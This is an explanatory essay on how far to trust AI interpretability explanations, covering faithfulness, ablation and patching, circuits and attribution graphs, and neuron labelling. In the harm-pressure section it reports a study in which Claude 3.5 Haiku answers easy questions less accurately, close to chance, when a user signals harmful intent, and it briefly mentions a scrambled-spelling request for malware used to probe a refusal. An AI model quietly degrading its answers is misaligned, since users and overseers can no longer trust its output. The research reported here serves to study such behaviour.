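# How far to trust different kinds of AI interpretability explanation, and how to check them

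## Four kinds of explanation and what it means to trust one

Interpretability is the part of AI research that tries to explain how a neural network arrives at its outputs. Much of the work now concerns language models, which are neural networks that predict text. Given the words so far, a language model computes a score for every possible next word or word fragment, and a program uses those scores to choose what comes next. Nobody writes the rules for computing the scores. Training adjusts billions of numbers inside the model until its predictions are good, but it doesn't show what those numbers do, so researchers have to work out explanations afterwards. These explanations can be sentences in ordinary language, scores for the words of the input, descriptions of single internal units, or diagrams of many units acting together. Researchers disagree about which kind deserves the most trust,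 partly because the kinds describe different things.

### What there is to explain

A model processes text in layers. For each piece of the text, every layer computes a list of numbers, often thousands long, and passes it on. This list is called an activation. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a piece for general readers by Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, compares activations to activity in the human brain because both hold information that nobody can easily read.

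A neuron is a single unit inside a layer, and its output is one number. Some neurons are easy to describe, such as one that gives high values on French text and values near zero on everything else. But a concept doesn't have to match any single neuron, as *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) explains in its survey of methods that look for causes inside networks. It may correspond to a direction in activation space, which is a weighted combination of neurons. For example, if two neurons output *p* and *q*, then 0.6*p* + 0.8*q* could track sarcasm even though neither *p* nor *q* does alone.

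When a trained tool finds such a direction, and researchers take it to stand for one concept, they have a learned feature. The best-known tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), which rewrites an activation *a* as a sum:

*a* ≈ *b* + *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + … + *f*ₙ*d*ₙ

Here each *d* is a direction the tool has learned, each *f* measures how strongly that direction is present, and *b* is a constant. Training rewards a close match to the original activation and penalises using many directions at once, so nearly all the *f* values are zero for any one activation. Researchers hope that the remaining few correspond to concepts a person would recognise. The training objective does not guarantee this, because several different sets of directions can satisfy it about equally well, as Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) point out in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*.

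Researchers can also reach into the network. An intervention is a deliberate change to a model's internals, such as removing, swapping or adding a signal, to see what happens to the output. In its simplest form the researcher picks an output measure *m* and an internal part *z*, runs the model twice on the same text, and compares:

effect of *z* = *m*(ordinary run) − *m*(run with *z* set to a new value)

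The new value might be zero, the average of *z* over many texts, or the value of *z* on another text. These choices can give different answers.

### One review, four claims

Suppose a model reads the following invented review and has to say whether it is positive or negative.

> The trailer promised a thriller. The plot is dull, and even the brilliant music cannot rescue it.

The model answers "negative". Its score for "negative" is 3.0 points higher than its score for "positive". This gap, called the margin, is the natural choice for *m* here.

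A text explanation might read, "The reviewer finds the plot dull, and the good music does not make up for it." The model may have written this when asked for its reasons, or a separate tool may have produced it from an activation. One such tool is a natural language autoencoder (NLA), a pair of models in which one turns an activation into text and the other rebuilds the activation from that text. Either way, the sentence can mislead, because it can give a reason why "negative" is the right label without explaining why the model gave that label.

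An input attribution for the same case is a row of scores, one for each word: 1.8 for "dull", 0.9 for "cannot", −0.6 for "brilliant", and small values elsewhere. The scores are meant to show that "dull" did most to produce the answer and that "brilliant" worked against it. They don't describe what happens between input and output. What "did most" means depends on the method. Sun's doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), describes several kinds. Some methods delete or mask a word and measure the change in the output. Others use gradients, which measure how fast the output would change if the word's internal representation shifted slightly. Shapley methods average a word's contribution over many combinations of words. Two of these methods can rank the words of the same review differently even when both are calculated correctly.

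The neuron claim is about a part inside the model: "Neuron 2,117 in layer 14 detects complaints of boredom, and here it pushed the answer towards 'negative'." It combines two claims, one about what activates the neuron and one about what its activity does later in the model. A researcher can be right about one and wrong about the other.

A circuit claim describes the whole route from prompt to answer. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines a circuit as a small subset of the network's computation, with individual units as its nodes and causal influences between them as its edges. For the review, a circuit claim might say that some early neurons respond to "dull", an attention head (a component that moves information from one position in the text to another) carries the signal to the end of the prompt, and two late neurons then raise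 the score for "negative". It would also say that these parts are enough to produce the answer. An attribution graph is a related diagram that shows, for one prompt, the estimated influences of learned features on each other and on the output.

Suppose that, unknown to anyone in the story, most reviews in the model's training data that opened by mentioning a trailer were scathing, and the word "trailer" accounts for most of the margin. The text explanation then summarizes the review fairly but gives a false account of the model. The attribution credits the wrong word, which can happen when a method never removes a word to test its effect. The neuron claim may be half right, since neuron 2,117 may well respond to complaints of boredom but have little influence on this answer. Every step in the circuit claim could be real, but the claim that those steps are enough would still be wrong, because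 the diagram omits the route from "trailer" that produced most of the margin.

Conversely, good evidence for an attribution is not evidence for any particular circuit. Suppose "dull" was the decisive word. It could have had its effect through a neuron for boredom, a rough tally of unfavourable words, or a memorised stock phrase, and the attribution would be equally correct in each case.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

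Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, give the two terms that most later work uses. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people. Faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the process the model used to reach its prediction. In the trailer story, the sentence about the dull plot is plausible but unfaithful. "The review mentions a trailer" is faithful, but most readers would reject it as silly, so choosing the explanation that makes more sense would mean choosing the wrong one.

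Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgement has no place in testing faithfulness, because people who understood the model well enough to tell a faithful explanation from an unfaithful one would not need the explanation. They rule out comparison with human-written answers for a similar reason. The problem is clearest when the model makes a mistake. Suppose the same model labels a rave review "negative" because it, too, opens with a trailer. A faithful explanation would give that bad reason, so a test that rewards explanations for resembling what a sensible person would say would score it poorly, even though faithful explanations are most useful for errors like this.

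Some tools are pushed more towards plausible explanations than faithful ones. A text generator trained on explanations people wrote will produce similar sentences, but nothing in that training ties them to the model's computation. The NLA is instead trained to rebuild the activation from the text, but *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) notes that this doesn't explicitly reward faithful text either. One result is that text explanations can contain confabulations, which are fluent but made-up claims.

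An explanation that is plausible but unfaithful may be the worst kind. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who receives a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning. An explanation that looked like nonsense would at least make the judge suspicious.

Usefulness, which Sun calls utility, is another quality that an explanation can have without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when the model is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the nicer-looking highlights and would make better decisions, even though the highlights had nothing to do with how the model worked.

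Faithfulness comes in degrees. An explanation is simpler than what it explains, so it will be wrong somewhere, and Jacovi and Goldberg think it is futile to look for a perfectly faithful method. They would rather ask how faithful a method is for a given model and task, or region of inputs. The explanation about "dull" might be right for most short reviews but wrong for those that mention trailers.

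Circuit researchers use the same word for something narrower. In Arora and colleagues' paper, faithfulness is a score for how much of the behaviour remains when only the circuit is left working and every other unit stays at its average value:

faithfulness of a circuit = (*m* with the circuit alone − *m* with no unit working normally) ÷ (*m* of the full model − *m* with no unit working normally)

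Say the margin is 3.0 in the full model and 0.2 when every unit is at its average. If the boredom circuit alone gives 2.7, its score is (2.7 − 0.2) ÷ (3.0 − 0.2), or about 0.89. In the trailer story it might give only 0.9, for a score of 0.25, which would reveal that the circuit is missing a route. But the score depends on which parts the researcher picked, not on their labels, so it would be the same if the researcher had wrongly labelled one of them "boredom".

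### Three grades of evidence

Researchers test faithfulness indirectly because nobody can observe a model's true reasoning directly and compare an explanation with it. Sun calls this an open validation problem. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) divides reverse engineering into splitting a network into parts, describing the parts, and validating the descriptions. The descriptions remain hypotheses until they are validated, and the validation can be weak or strong.

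At the weakest grade, an explanation fits what somebody has already observed. For example, a researcher collects the fifty reviews on which neuron 2,117 is most active, sees that most of them complain of boredom, and writes "detects complaints of boredom". The researcher chose this description to fit the reviews, but "responds to remarks about plot" or "responds to short, harsh sentences" might fit them too.

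A stronger test is whether the explanation predicts new observations. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, use a distinction from the philosophy of science between accuracy and fruitfulness. Accuracy is how probable the explanation makes the data already in hand, and fruitfulness is how probable it makes data that were not available when it was devised. The difference is like that between a model's performance on its training data and on a fresh test set. New data are more useful when a researcher chooses them to try to prove the explanation wrong. Suppose the candidate explanations are "boredom", "plot" and "short and harsh". An admiring review of a film's plot would separate "boredom" from "plot", and a long, gentle complaint of tedium would separate "boredom" from "short and harsh".

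Neither grade shows that the neuron affects the model's answer. An earlier part of the network might respond to an unfavourable tone and feed both neuron 2,117 and, by a separate path, the final answer. The neuron would then predict the label on new reviews, but switching it off would not change the answer. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) distinguishes information that a researcher can observe in activations from information that the model causally uses.

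The strongest of the three grades is therefore that the explanation predicts the result of an intervention. If neuron 2,117 pushed the answer towards "negative", setting it to zero should shrink the margin, and the researcher should be able to predict this beforehand. If a claim is about words rather than internals, the test is to change the words. For the film review, the three grades are roughly as follows.

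| Claim | Fits past observations | Predicts new observations | Predicts a deliberate change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text explanation | The sentence agrees with the review and the label | People who see a similar review and the explanation can guess the model's label | Rewriting the review so that the plot is gripping flips the label |
| Input attribution | "Dull" scores high in a review that the model labels negative | Lightly reworded versions get the same label and similar scores | Erasing the top-scoring words removes most of the margin, and erasing low-scoring words barely moves it |
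| Neuron claim | The neuron is active on the reviews behind the description | The description predicts the neuron's activity on unseen reviews | Setting the neuron to zero shrinks the margin |
| Circuit claim | The parts are active where the diagram has them | The same parts are active on other reviews of dull films | The circuit alone preserves the margin, and the model without it loses the margin |

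Joshi and colleagues sort evidence using the computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder, whose rungs do not match these grades one to one. Fitting old data and predicting new data are both on the bottom rung, association. Intervention is the middle rung. The top rung is for counterfactual claims, about what the model would have done on one particular input under a change that nobody made. Joshi and colleagues consider these claims largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. Their rule is that evidence from one rung does not justify a claim on the next. A writer can easily break this rule by choosing too strong a verb. In a pilot review of 50 papers, they judged that about half the claims could be read as stronger than the evidence behind them. Interventions also have limits. If silencing neuron 2,117 shrinks the margin, that shows the neuron matters under that change on those reviews,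 but not whether other parts could do the same job.

### No agreed ranking

Circuits don't always have the strongest evidence behind them, nor text explanations the weakest. A researcher may draw a circuit and never test it, and can test a text explanation by intervention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this when they edited a text explanation and so changed the rhyme a model went on to write. The field also has no standard way to evaluate explanations. Mueller and colleagues found that most studies devise their own evaluations, and Sun argues that no single form of explanation or metric is enough for every task.

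There are five competing views about which explanations to trust. The circuits-first view is that an account of the internal route from input to output deserves the most trust, provided it has survived interventions. The causal approach of Mueller and colleagues comes closest to this view. Arora and colleagues put neurons first, arguing that neurons are part of the model itself while learned features come from an imperfect approximation of it. Other researchers trust input attributions if the scoring method has a mathematical guarantee, for instance that the scores add up to the change in output they are supposed to explain. Anthropic treats text from its NLAs as a source of leads, reading it for recurring themes and looking for independent confirmation before fully trusting a finding. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Google DeepMind's interpretability team measures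 progress by usefulness, meaning whether a method helps with a concrete task chosen to stand in for a larger goal.

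## The view that circuit claims tested by intervention deserve most trust

The case for trusting tested circuits begins with a definition of causal dependence that Mueller and colleagues take from the philosopher David Lewis: an event E depends causally on an event C if E would have happened had C happened, and would not have happened had C not happened. Watching part of a network at work addresses only the first condition, so researchers have to intervene to learn about the second.

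The difference matters for predicting what a model will do in new situations. Mueller and colleagues point out that when a model refuses a request, the refusal may depend on an internal concept of toxicity, or only on something that often accompanies toxic text, such as the mention of a particular demographic group. Either would produce many of the same refusals, but a model that relied on toxicity itself would be far more likely to refuse the right requests in unfamiliar cases.

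Problems with probes also pushed researchers towards intervention. A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property, such as whether a noun is plural, from a model's activations. Probes became popular in the late 2010s, when language models had improved sharply and nobody knew why. But Mueller and colleagues write that probing studies lacked consistent baselines and often made claims that nobody had tested causally.

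Learned features, too, can be active without affecting the answer. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes two features that were active when a model answered "What is the color of grass?" Both responded to text about green, promoted green-related words and sat in similar middle layers. Suppressing one changed the answer from "Green" to "Red", while suppressing the other did not change it. The second feature turned out to concern colour codes. When the researchers asked for the hex value of green, suppressing that feature changed the answer to the code for blue.

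The researchers then collected ten groups of similar-looking features in which only one feature per group affected the answer, and asked Claude Opus 4.7 to guess which one. On a scale where 0 is perfect and random guessing averages 0.5, the model scored 0.457 when it saw the texts that activated each feature most, only slightly better than chance. Adding information such as which later features each one connects to improved the score to 0.355. The researchers chose these groups because the features looked alike, so the task is probably easier for most features.

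### Ablation, patching and steering

Much of the standard toolkit comes from work on one small task. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", a language model should continue with "Mary", the indirect object. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small does this. It is a 2019 language model, tiny by present standards, with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. They measured its output as the score for the correct name minus the score for the other name, which averaged 3.56.

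Researchers ablate, or switch off, a part of a model by overwriting its output and letting everything after it recompute. Zero is the simplest replacement, but it isn't neutral, because later parts may rely on the part's usual average output as if it were a constant. Wang and colleagues instead used the part's average output over sentences of the same form with three unrelated names. This removes the information about which name appears where, but keeps what all the sentences share, such as that a name comes next.

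Activation patching replaces an activation in one run of the model with its value from another run. In a second prompt, Mary gives the drink, so the right continuation is "John". The researcher runs the model on this prompt and saves the activations, then runs it on the original prompt with one head's output replaced by the saved value. If the margin for "Mary" collapses, that head was carrying information about who gave the drink. The researcher can also do the reverse, patching a value from the original prompt into a run on the second prompt and checking whether this restores "Mary". The two experiments can give different results. If another part of the network can do a head's job, that head may look unnecessary in the first experiment but sufficient in the second.

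Patching a head changes what every later part of the model receives, so it doesn't show whether the head affects the output directly or through other heads. Path patching, which Wang and colleagues introduced, separates these two effects. The researcher picks a sender and a receiver, then replaces the sender's value with its value from the other prompt, but only in the receiver's input. Every other part still gets the original value. The researcher tests each possible sender this way to find which heads directly affect the final scores, then which heads affect those heads, and so on back to the input.

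Steering shifts a model's activations along a chosen direction instead of swapping a value. The researcher adds some amount of a learned feature or multiplies its activation, often by a negative number. The features in Anthropic's studies are never negative in an ordinary run, so multiplying by a negative number is a stronger intervention than removing the feature.

### Three tests for a circuit

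The first test is faithfulness in the circuit researcher's narrower sense. Suppose the full model's margin is 4.0, the margin with every part ablated is 0.5, and the circuit alone gives 3.3. The score is then:

(3.3 − 0.5) ÷ (4.0 − 0.5) = 2.8 ÷ 3.5 = 0.80

The subtraction removes the 0.5 preference for the right answer that the fully ablated model still has, which shouldn't count towards the circuit's score. Without it, the score would be 3.3 ÷ 4.0, or about 0.83. A circuit can score above 1 if it leaves out parts that work against the right answer, and below 0 if it does worse than the fully ablated model.

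A circuit can get a high score and still leave out parts that the model uses. Wang and colleagues imagine a model with two identical circuits, either of which is enough to produce the answer. A researcher who found only one would get a perfect score but miss half of the mechanism. They therefore also test for completeness, which requires the circuit and the full model to stay similar after the researcher removes the same parts from both. If removing some set of heads drops the circuit's margin to 0.6 but the full model's only to 3.1, the gap of 2.5 means that the model has another way of getting the answer outside the circuit.

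A circuit can also include too much and still be faithful and complete, as the whole network trivially is. Minimality requires that removing any part of the circuit makes a real difference, either when the circuit is intact or after some other parts have been removed.

### The indirect-object circuit

The circuit that Wang and colleagues found has 26 attention heads, which together find the names in a sentence, discard any name that occurs twice, and output the one that is left. Some heads detect that "John" has appeared before. Others carry that signal to the end of the sentence, where it steers the "name mover" heads away from "John", so they attend to "Mary" and copy it. To check the copying, the researchers simulated a name mover attending fully to a single name. That name was among the top five predictions more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

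The circuit alone preserved 87% of the full model's margin (Wang and colleagues did not subtract a baseline here). Every head passed the minimality test, though some accounted for as little as 1% of the margin. The circuit did worse on the completeness test. Removing random sets of heads, or a whole class of heads at once, produced only small gaps between circuit and model, but a search for the most damaging sets found gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original margin. The researchers mostly could not interpret those sets.

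Wang and colleagues had already found a reason for caution about whether the circuit was complete. When they ablated all the name movers at once, the margin fell by only 5%, because other heads took over the copying. They identified eight of these backup heads and guessed that they come from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network. Whatever the cause, removing a part that is in use may hardly change the output, so an ablation with little effect is weak evidence that the part is idle.

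Faithfulness alone would also have favoured a poorer account. The researchers compared their circuit with a simpler one that left out the backup heads and the heads that work against the right answer. The simpler circuit's margin came within 0.1 of the full model's, while their own circuit's missed by 0.46. The simpler circuit's problem showed up only in the completeness tests, where random removals were enough to expose large gaps.

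The circuit did lead to a successful prediction on new text. If the model relies on spotting the repeated name, mentioning Mary twice as well should confuse it. With an extra sentence about Mary, GPT-2 small preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. An extra sentence about John had no such effect. Wang and colleagues admit that someone could have thought of this test without knowing the circuit. They also left the neuron layers almost unexamined, although the model could not do the task when all the neuron layers after the first were ablated.

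### How far the score depends on the test

The 87% figure comes from one way of running the test. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, compared seven earlier circuit studies and found that no two had used the same procedure. The studies differed in whether they replaced whole heads or individual connections between heads, whether they used averages or single values from another prompt as replacements, and whether they ablated at every word or only at particular positions. When Miller and colleagues varied these choices on the indirect-object circuit, scores ranged from below 0% to above 100%. The version that best matched the original hypothesis, which ablates connections at the positions the circuit specifies, had a median score well over 100%.

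The average also hid wide variation between prompts. Even with the procedure fixed, scores for the middle half of the prompts spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of percent. A circuit can get a good average because prompts on which it overshoots cancel out those on which it fails.

In the same paper, Miller and colleagues give defenders of circuits a reply by arguing that the choice of ablation partly defines the task. They show this on a tiny model built from a known program, so its correct circuit is known. One connection carries only the positions of the characters, which are the same for every input. Ablating it with values from another input preserves that information, so the connection looks unnecessary, while ablating it with zeros destroys the information and makes the connection look essential. Earlier researchers had rated three automatic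 search methods as imperfect on this model because they searched with one kind of ablation and graded the results with the other. When Miller and colleagues used the same kind for both, all three methods found the correct circuit exactly. Similarly, zero ablation on the names task tests for everything the model needs to output "Mary", including whatever determines that a name is due, while mean ablation tests only how the model chooses between the names.

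This reply explains only some of the variation. Replacing activations with zeros does test something different from replacing them with averages. But the score for the indirect-object circuit also rose with the number of sentences used to compute the averages, and it changed depending on whether the researchers averaged the margins before or after turning them into percentages. It's hard to see how those choices would change what the test measures. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues, still argues that the field needs standardised evaluation and proposes its own framework.

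Results depend on the prompts as well as the procedure. Miller and colleagues found consistently higher scores when the sentence introduced the two names in one order than in the other. *Finding Highly Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) traced a separate circuit for each prompt in three models and concluded that there is no single circuit for the task. The circuits varied systematically with the form of the sentence, so prompts fell into clusters with similar circuits.

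*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) used an automatic method, limited to 5% of GPT-2's connections, to find a circuit on prompts with two people. The circuit seemed to transfer poorly to other forms of prompt, scoring −0.41 on prompts with added filler and −0.62 on prompts with three people. But it scored only 0.07 on the prompts it was found on, so the low scores must come partly from the circuit's small size or the search method rather than from the change of prompt.

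### Attribution graphs

If the mechanism varies from prompt to prompt, researchers can explain one prompt at a time. Attribution graphs do this. Their parts are learned features instead of attention heads, which Sharkey and colleagues note often do several unrelated jobs. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic builds these graphs.

1. Researchers train a cross-layer transcoder. Besides attention heads, a language model's layers contain blocks of neurons, which process the information at each word. The transcoder learns a large set of features, few of them active at once, that together reproduce the output of the neuron blocks. Each feature reads from one layer and can write to that layer and all later ones.
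2. They put the transcoder in place of the neurons. This gives the replacement model, which runs on features that people have some hope of reading.
3. For the prompt under study, they measure how far the transcoder's output is from that of the real neurons at every layer and word, and add the difference back as an error term. They also copy the attention patterns from the original model and hold them fixed. The result gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt.
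4. They compute how much each active feature adds to each later feature and to the answer.
5. They prune the graph, which typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and loses about 20% of the explained behaviour, and group related features by hand.

Because everything else is fixed, the influences in step 4 are simple products:

influence of *s* on *t* = activation of *s* × weight from *s* to *t*

The influences arriving at a feature add up to its total input. Suppose a "Texas" feature has activation 2.0 and a weight of 0.6 to a "say Austin" feature, so it contributes 1.2. A "capital" feature contributes 0.9 and an error term contributes 0.5, for a total of 2.6. Nearly a fifth of the total therefore comes from the error term, which nobody can interpret. That part also can't be traced further back, because error terms in the graph have outputs but no inputs.

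The exact match in step 3 is no evidence that the graph is right, because the researchers added error terms to correct every difference. A fairer test of the transcoder is to run the replacement model without those terms. For an 18-layer research model, the replacement then chose the same next word as the original on 50% of test prompts, after Ameisen and colleagues had excluded the easiest ones.

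The real test is to intervene on the original model. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, did this for Claude 3.5 Haiku with the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". In the graph, Dallas led to Texas, and Texas and "capital" together led to Austin. Dallas also led directly to Austin. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features and left the "say a capital" features largely unchanged, as the graph predicted. When the researchers instead suppressed the Texas features and switched on California features, which they had found with a prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

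That swap is better evidence than an ablation that only breaks the answer, because almost any damage to a model can make it wrong, while few changes would make it name the capital of California. The researchers had also fixed their labels and groupings before they measured the effects.

Some interventions in these studies are less informative than others. The technique holds the model's activations at chosen values up to a certain layer, so some effects before that layer are bound to agree with the graph. Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge this and give most weight to changes in the model's output.

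### How often the graphs work

Lindsey and colleagues estimated in March 2025 that their graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They published the successes, and even in those cases they think they captured only a small part of what the model was doing. The estimate is rough and depends on what the researchers found satisfying.

Figures from 2026 measure something narrower, which is how much of a graph runs through features rather than error terms. The replacement score is the share of influence on the answer that researchers can trace back to the input words. The completeness score, which is different from the completeness of a circuit, gives partial credit for the share of inputs to the important nodes that comes from features. Ameisen and colleagues reported 0.61 and 0.80 for a representative graph of their 18-layer model. *CLT-Forge* (2026), a software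 library for building these graphs, reaches about 0.8 and 0.95 on both GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B, a small open model from Meta. Because the models and settings differ, the rise is not a clean measure of progress, and it doesn't mean that people now understand more than a quarter of prompts. But coverage this good no longer requires a company's private tools. Neuronpedia, a public platform for interpretability research, reports that groups at several organisations have replicated the method, and it also describes the graphs as hypotheses to be checked by intervention.

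*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) stresses that interpreting a graph takes a lot of human work for each prompt. Even after pruning, a graph often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections. A graph for one prompt also doesn't show how the model handles other prompts. Lindsey and colleagues call their cases existence proofs because they show that a mechanism operates somewhere, but not how widely. In their study of rhyming poems, for instance, they found features for a planned rhyme word in only about half of the poems.

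### Where the replacement model falls short

More seriously, the replacement model may reach the same outputs through a different mechanism. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* objects that the transcoder counts as faithful when its outputs match the original's. Two mechanisms that always agree in tests would then count as equally faithful, even if the readable one corresponds to nothing in the real model. Ameisen and colleagues accept that matching outputs do not guarantee a matching mechanism. In their example, when they use a separate transcoder for each layer, features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforce each other over several layers. The cross-layer version compresses the Copenhagen features into the first layer, so the graph cannot show this back-and-forth if the real model has it.

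They reply, first, that the transcoder has to match the original model at every layer, not just in the final answer, which rules out many transcoders that reach the same answer by a different mechanism. Second, the interventions take place in the original model, so if that model doesn't use the transcoder's mechanism, predictions based on it should be bad. When Ameisen and colleagues ablated features and compared the effects on later features with those the graphs predicted, the rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 would mean that the graphs put all the effects in the right order. One layer after a change, the replacement model and the original responded in reasonably similar ways, but the discrepancies grew with every further layer.

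*DifFRACT* (2026) repeats this kind of check on an image generator, FLUX.1 [schnell]. It notes that an experiment inside the replacement model is useless here, because the graph came from that model and will always agree with it. In the original model, the correlations between predicted and actual effects were comparable to those for language models. But among weak and moderate influences, pairs with similar predicted effects could differ tenfold or more in their actual effects. So the graphs seem fairly good at identifying strong influences but poor at estimating the strength of the others. That supports a claim like "Texas features promote Austin", but not a precise account of how much each part contributed. Passing such tests also doesn't rule out a different circuit that would pass them too.

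Error terms can also hide the part of the computation that researchers want to explain. Ameisen and colleagues used scrambled spelling to ask Claude 3.5 Haiku for password-stealing software, and the model refused. Nearly all the graph's nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so the researchers could not trace what had triggered the refusal. The transcoder reproduces such strange inputs badly because they are rare in its training data, although safety researchers may care more about them than about questions on state capitals. The graphs also normally leave out inactive features, even though some answers depend on a feature being suppressed. For example, familiar names suppress "can't answer" features in Claude 3.5 Haiku, and the researchers had to compare prompts with known and unknown names to find them.

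### Attention and the harm-pressure study

The most serious gap in the early graphs was that they did not explain attention. Step 3 copies the attention patterns from the original model, so a graph shows what information moved between words but not why it moved. Ameisen and colleagues called the graphs essentially useless for prompts such as a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The graph traced the answer "B" to a feature that was active on the text after "(B)", but did not show how the model picked out 1945.

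Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) filled part of this gap four months later with a method that explains attention patterns through interactions between features. An attention head sets how much one word attends to another by comparing a "query" from the first with a "key" from the second. If both consist of features, each pair of query feature and key feature raises or lowers the attention. The drawback is that the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of features.

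Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) applied this way of analysing attention to a behaviour it calls harm pressure. It presents its results as preliminary, like experiments a colleague might share at a lab meeting. The researchers wrote 129 two-option questions, and Claude 3.5 Haiku answered all of them correctly. When they preceded each question with a statement suggesting that the user would use the answer to do harm, accuracy fell to 48.1%.

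The researchers found that the model had apparently kept track of the right answer, since in about 93% of cases the features that mark an option as correct were still more active on the correct one. But the usual attention heads often attended more to the incorrect option, so the error did not come from a later part of the model reversing a correct choice by the heads. The remaining possible cause was a feature the researchers named "refuse and redirect", which is active when the model detects harm in a request and offers something else instead. Steering against this feature brought accuracy back to 93%, and so did steering only the queries of some middle-layer heads.

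The researchers compared the feature's interactions in an attention head with those of 1,000 random pairs of features. It had almost no interaction with the "correct answer" features, but a strongly negative interaction with features that detect harm, 3.4 standard deviations below the average. On this account, the model attends less to text it has marked as harmful, so the correct option receives less attention. The researchers tested this by steering the harm-detection feature as well.

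| Condition | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Question alone | 100% |
| With the statement of harmful intent | 48.1% |
| Same, with "refuse and redirect" suppressed | 93% |
| Same, with "harm detection" boosted on the incorrect option | 81% |
| Same, with "harm detection" suppressed on the correct option | No consistent recovery |

The recovery to 93% is strong evidence that the refusal feature causes most of the drop. A single feature has a large effect, and random damage would be unlikely to make the model more accurate. The 81% also fits the proposed mechanism, since making the wrong option look harmful should push attention back to the right one. Guessing would score 50% on these questions, so 48.1% is consistent with a model whose attention has become muddled between the options, though consistent withholding on half of the questions would produce the same score.

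The last row doesn't fit this explanation. If the correct option loses attention because it is marked as harmful, removing the mark should help, but it didn't do so reliably. The researchers suggest that the model may assess harm across many layers or through several features at once, so suppressing one feature isn't enough. They also found that error components, the part of the activations their features don't capture, interact with the refusal feature in ways they couldn't yet explain.

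## The view that single neurons are reliable enough to build on

Claims about neurons avoid the problem of error terms because neurons are part of the original model, so a correct description of a neuron describes something the model itself computes. Even so, most of the field stopped working with single neurons in the early 2020s because the descriptions kept failing. In 2026 several groups argued for returning to single neurons, using better labels and offering a different explanation of why the earlier work had failed.

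### Why researchers gave up on neurons

The best-known problem case is a neuron in InceptionV1, an early image-recognition model, that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to several things that seem unrelated. A label such as "detects cats" would fit only some of the images that activate this neuron.

The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by assigning each concept a combination of neurons. Suppose a layer has four neurons, and each concept activates a different pair of them. Four neurons form six pairs, so the layer can represent six concepts, and each neuron is active for three concepts that may have nothing in common. This works only if the concepts are rare enough that they seldom occur together. When only neurons 1 and 2 are active, the concept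 must be the one assigned to that pair. When all four are active, the layer could be representing the concepts assigned to pairs 1-2 and 3-4, or those assigned to 1-3 and 2-4. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), an Anthropic study, compares this to compressed sensing, a technique for recovering a signal from few measurements when most of the signal is zero.

If networks work like this, labelling neurons one at a time can't succeed, because identifying a concept requires both neurons in a pair. This is the main reason researchers turned to sparse autoencoders.

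Neurons can be polysemantic without superposition. The research note *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* gives three ways this could happen. In one of them, there are no more concepts than neurons, but the concepts' directions don't line up with single neurons. With two neurons *p* and *q*, one concept could be the direction 0.6*p* + 0.8*q* and another 0.8*p* − 0.6*q*. These directions are perpendicular, so the concepts don't interfere, yet both neurons respond to both concepts.

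Neuron labels can also depend on the dataset used to produce them. Researchers usually label a neuron by reading the texts that activate it most. Bolukbasi and colleagues showed in 2021 that the top sentences for a neuron in BERT, an earlier language model, could suggest one clear concept in one dataset and a different concept in another. When that happens, a label fits the texts it was based on but doesn't reliably predict which new texts will activate the neuron. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) lists the BERT result among the findings that turned researchers away from neurons.

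### Labels written by a language model

Large models have hundreds of thousands of neurons, too many for people to label by hand. In 2023 Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI automated the work, using GPT-4 to label all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, a larger version of the model in which researchers found the indirect-object circuit. Their method has three steps:

1. GPT-4 reads passages that strongly activate a neuron and writes a short description of what they have in common.
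2. GPT-4 then gets only the description and some text, and predicts how active the neuron will be on each word.
3. A program computes the correlation between the predicted and the real activations. A score of 1 means that they rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means that they are unrelated.

By this measure, most of the labels were poor. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) reports that about 1,000 neurons scored at least 0.8. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) gives a figure of about 1,700, which is still under 1% of the total. Feldhus and Kopf also point out that a high score may reflect the predicting model's skill at matching patterns rather than the quality of the description.

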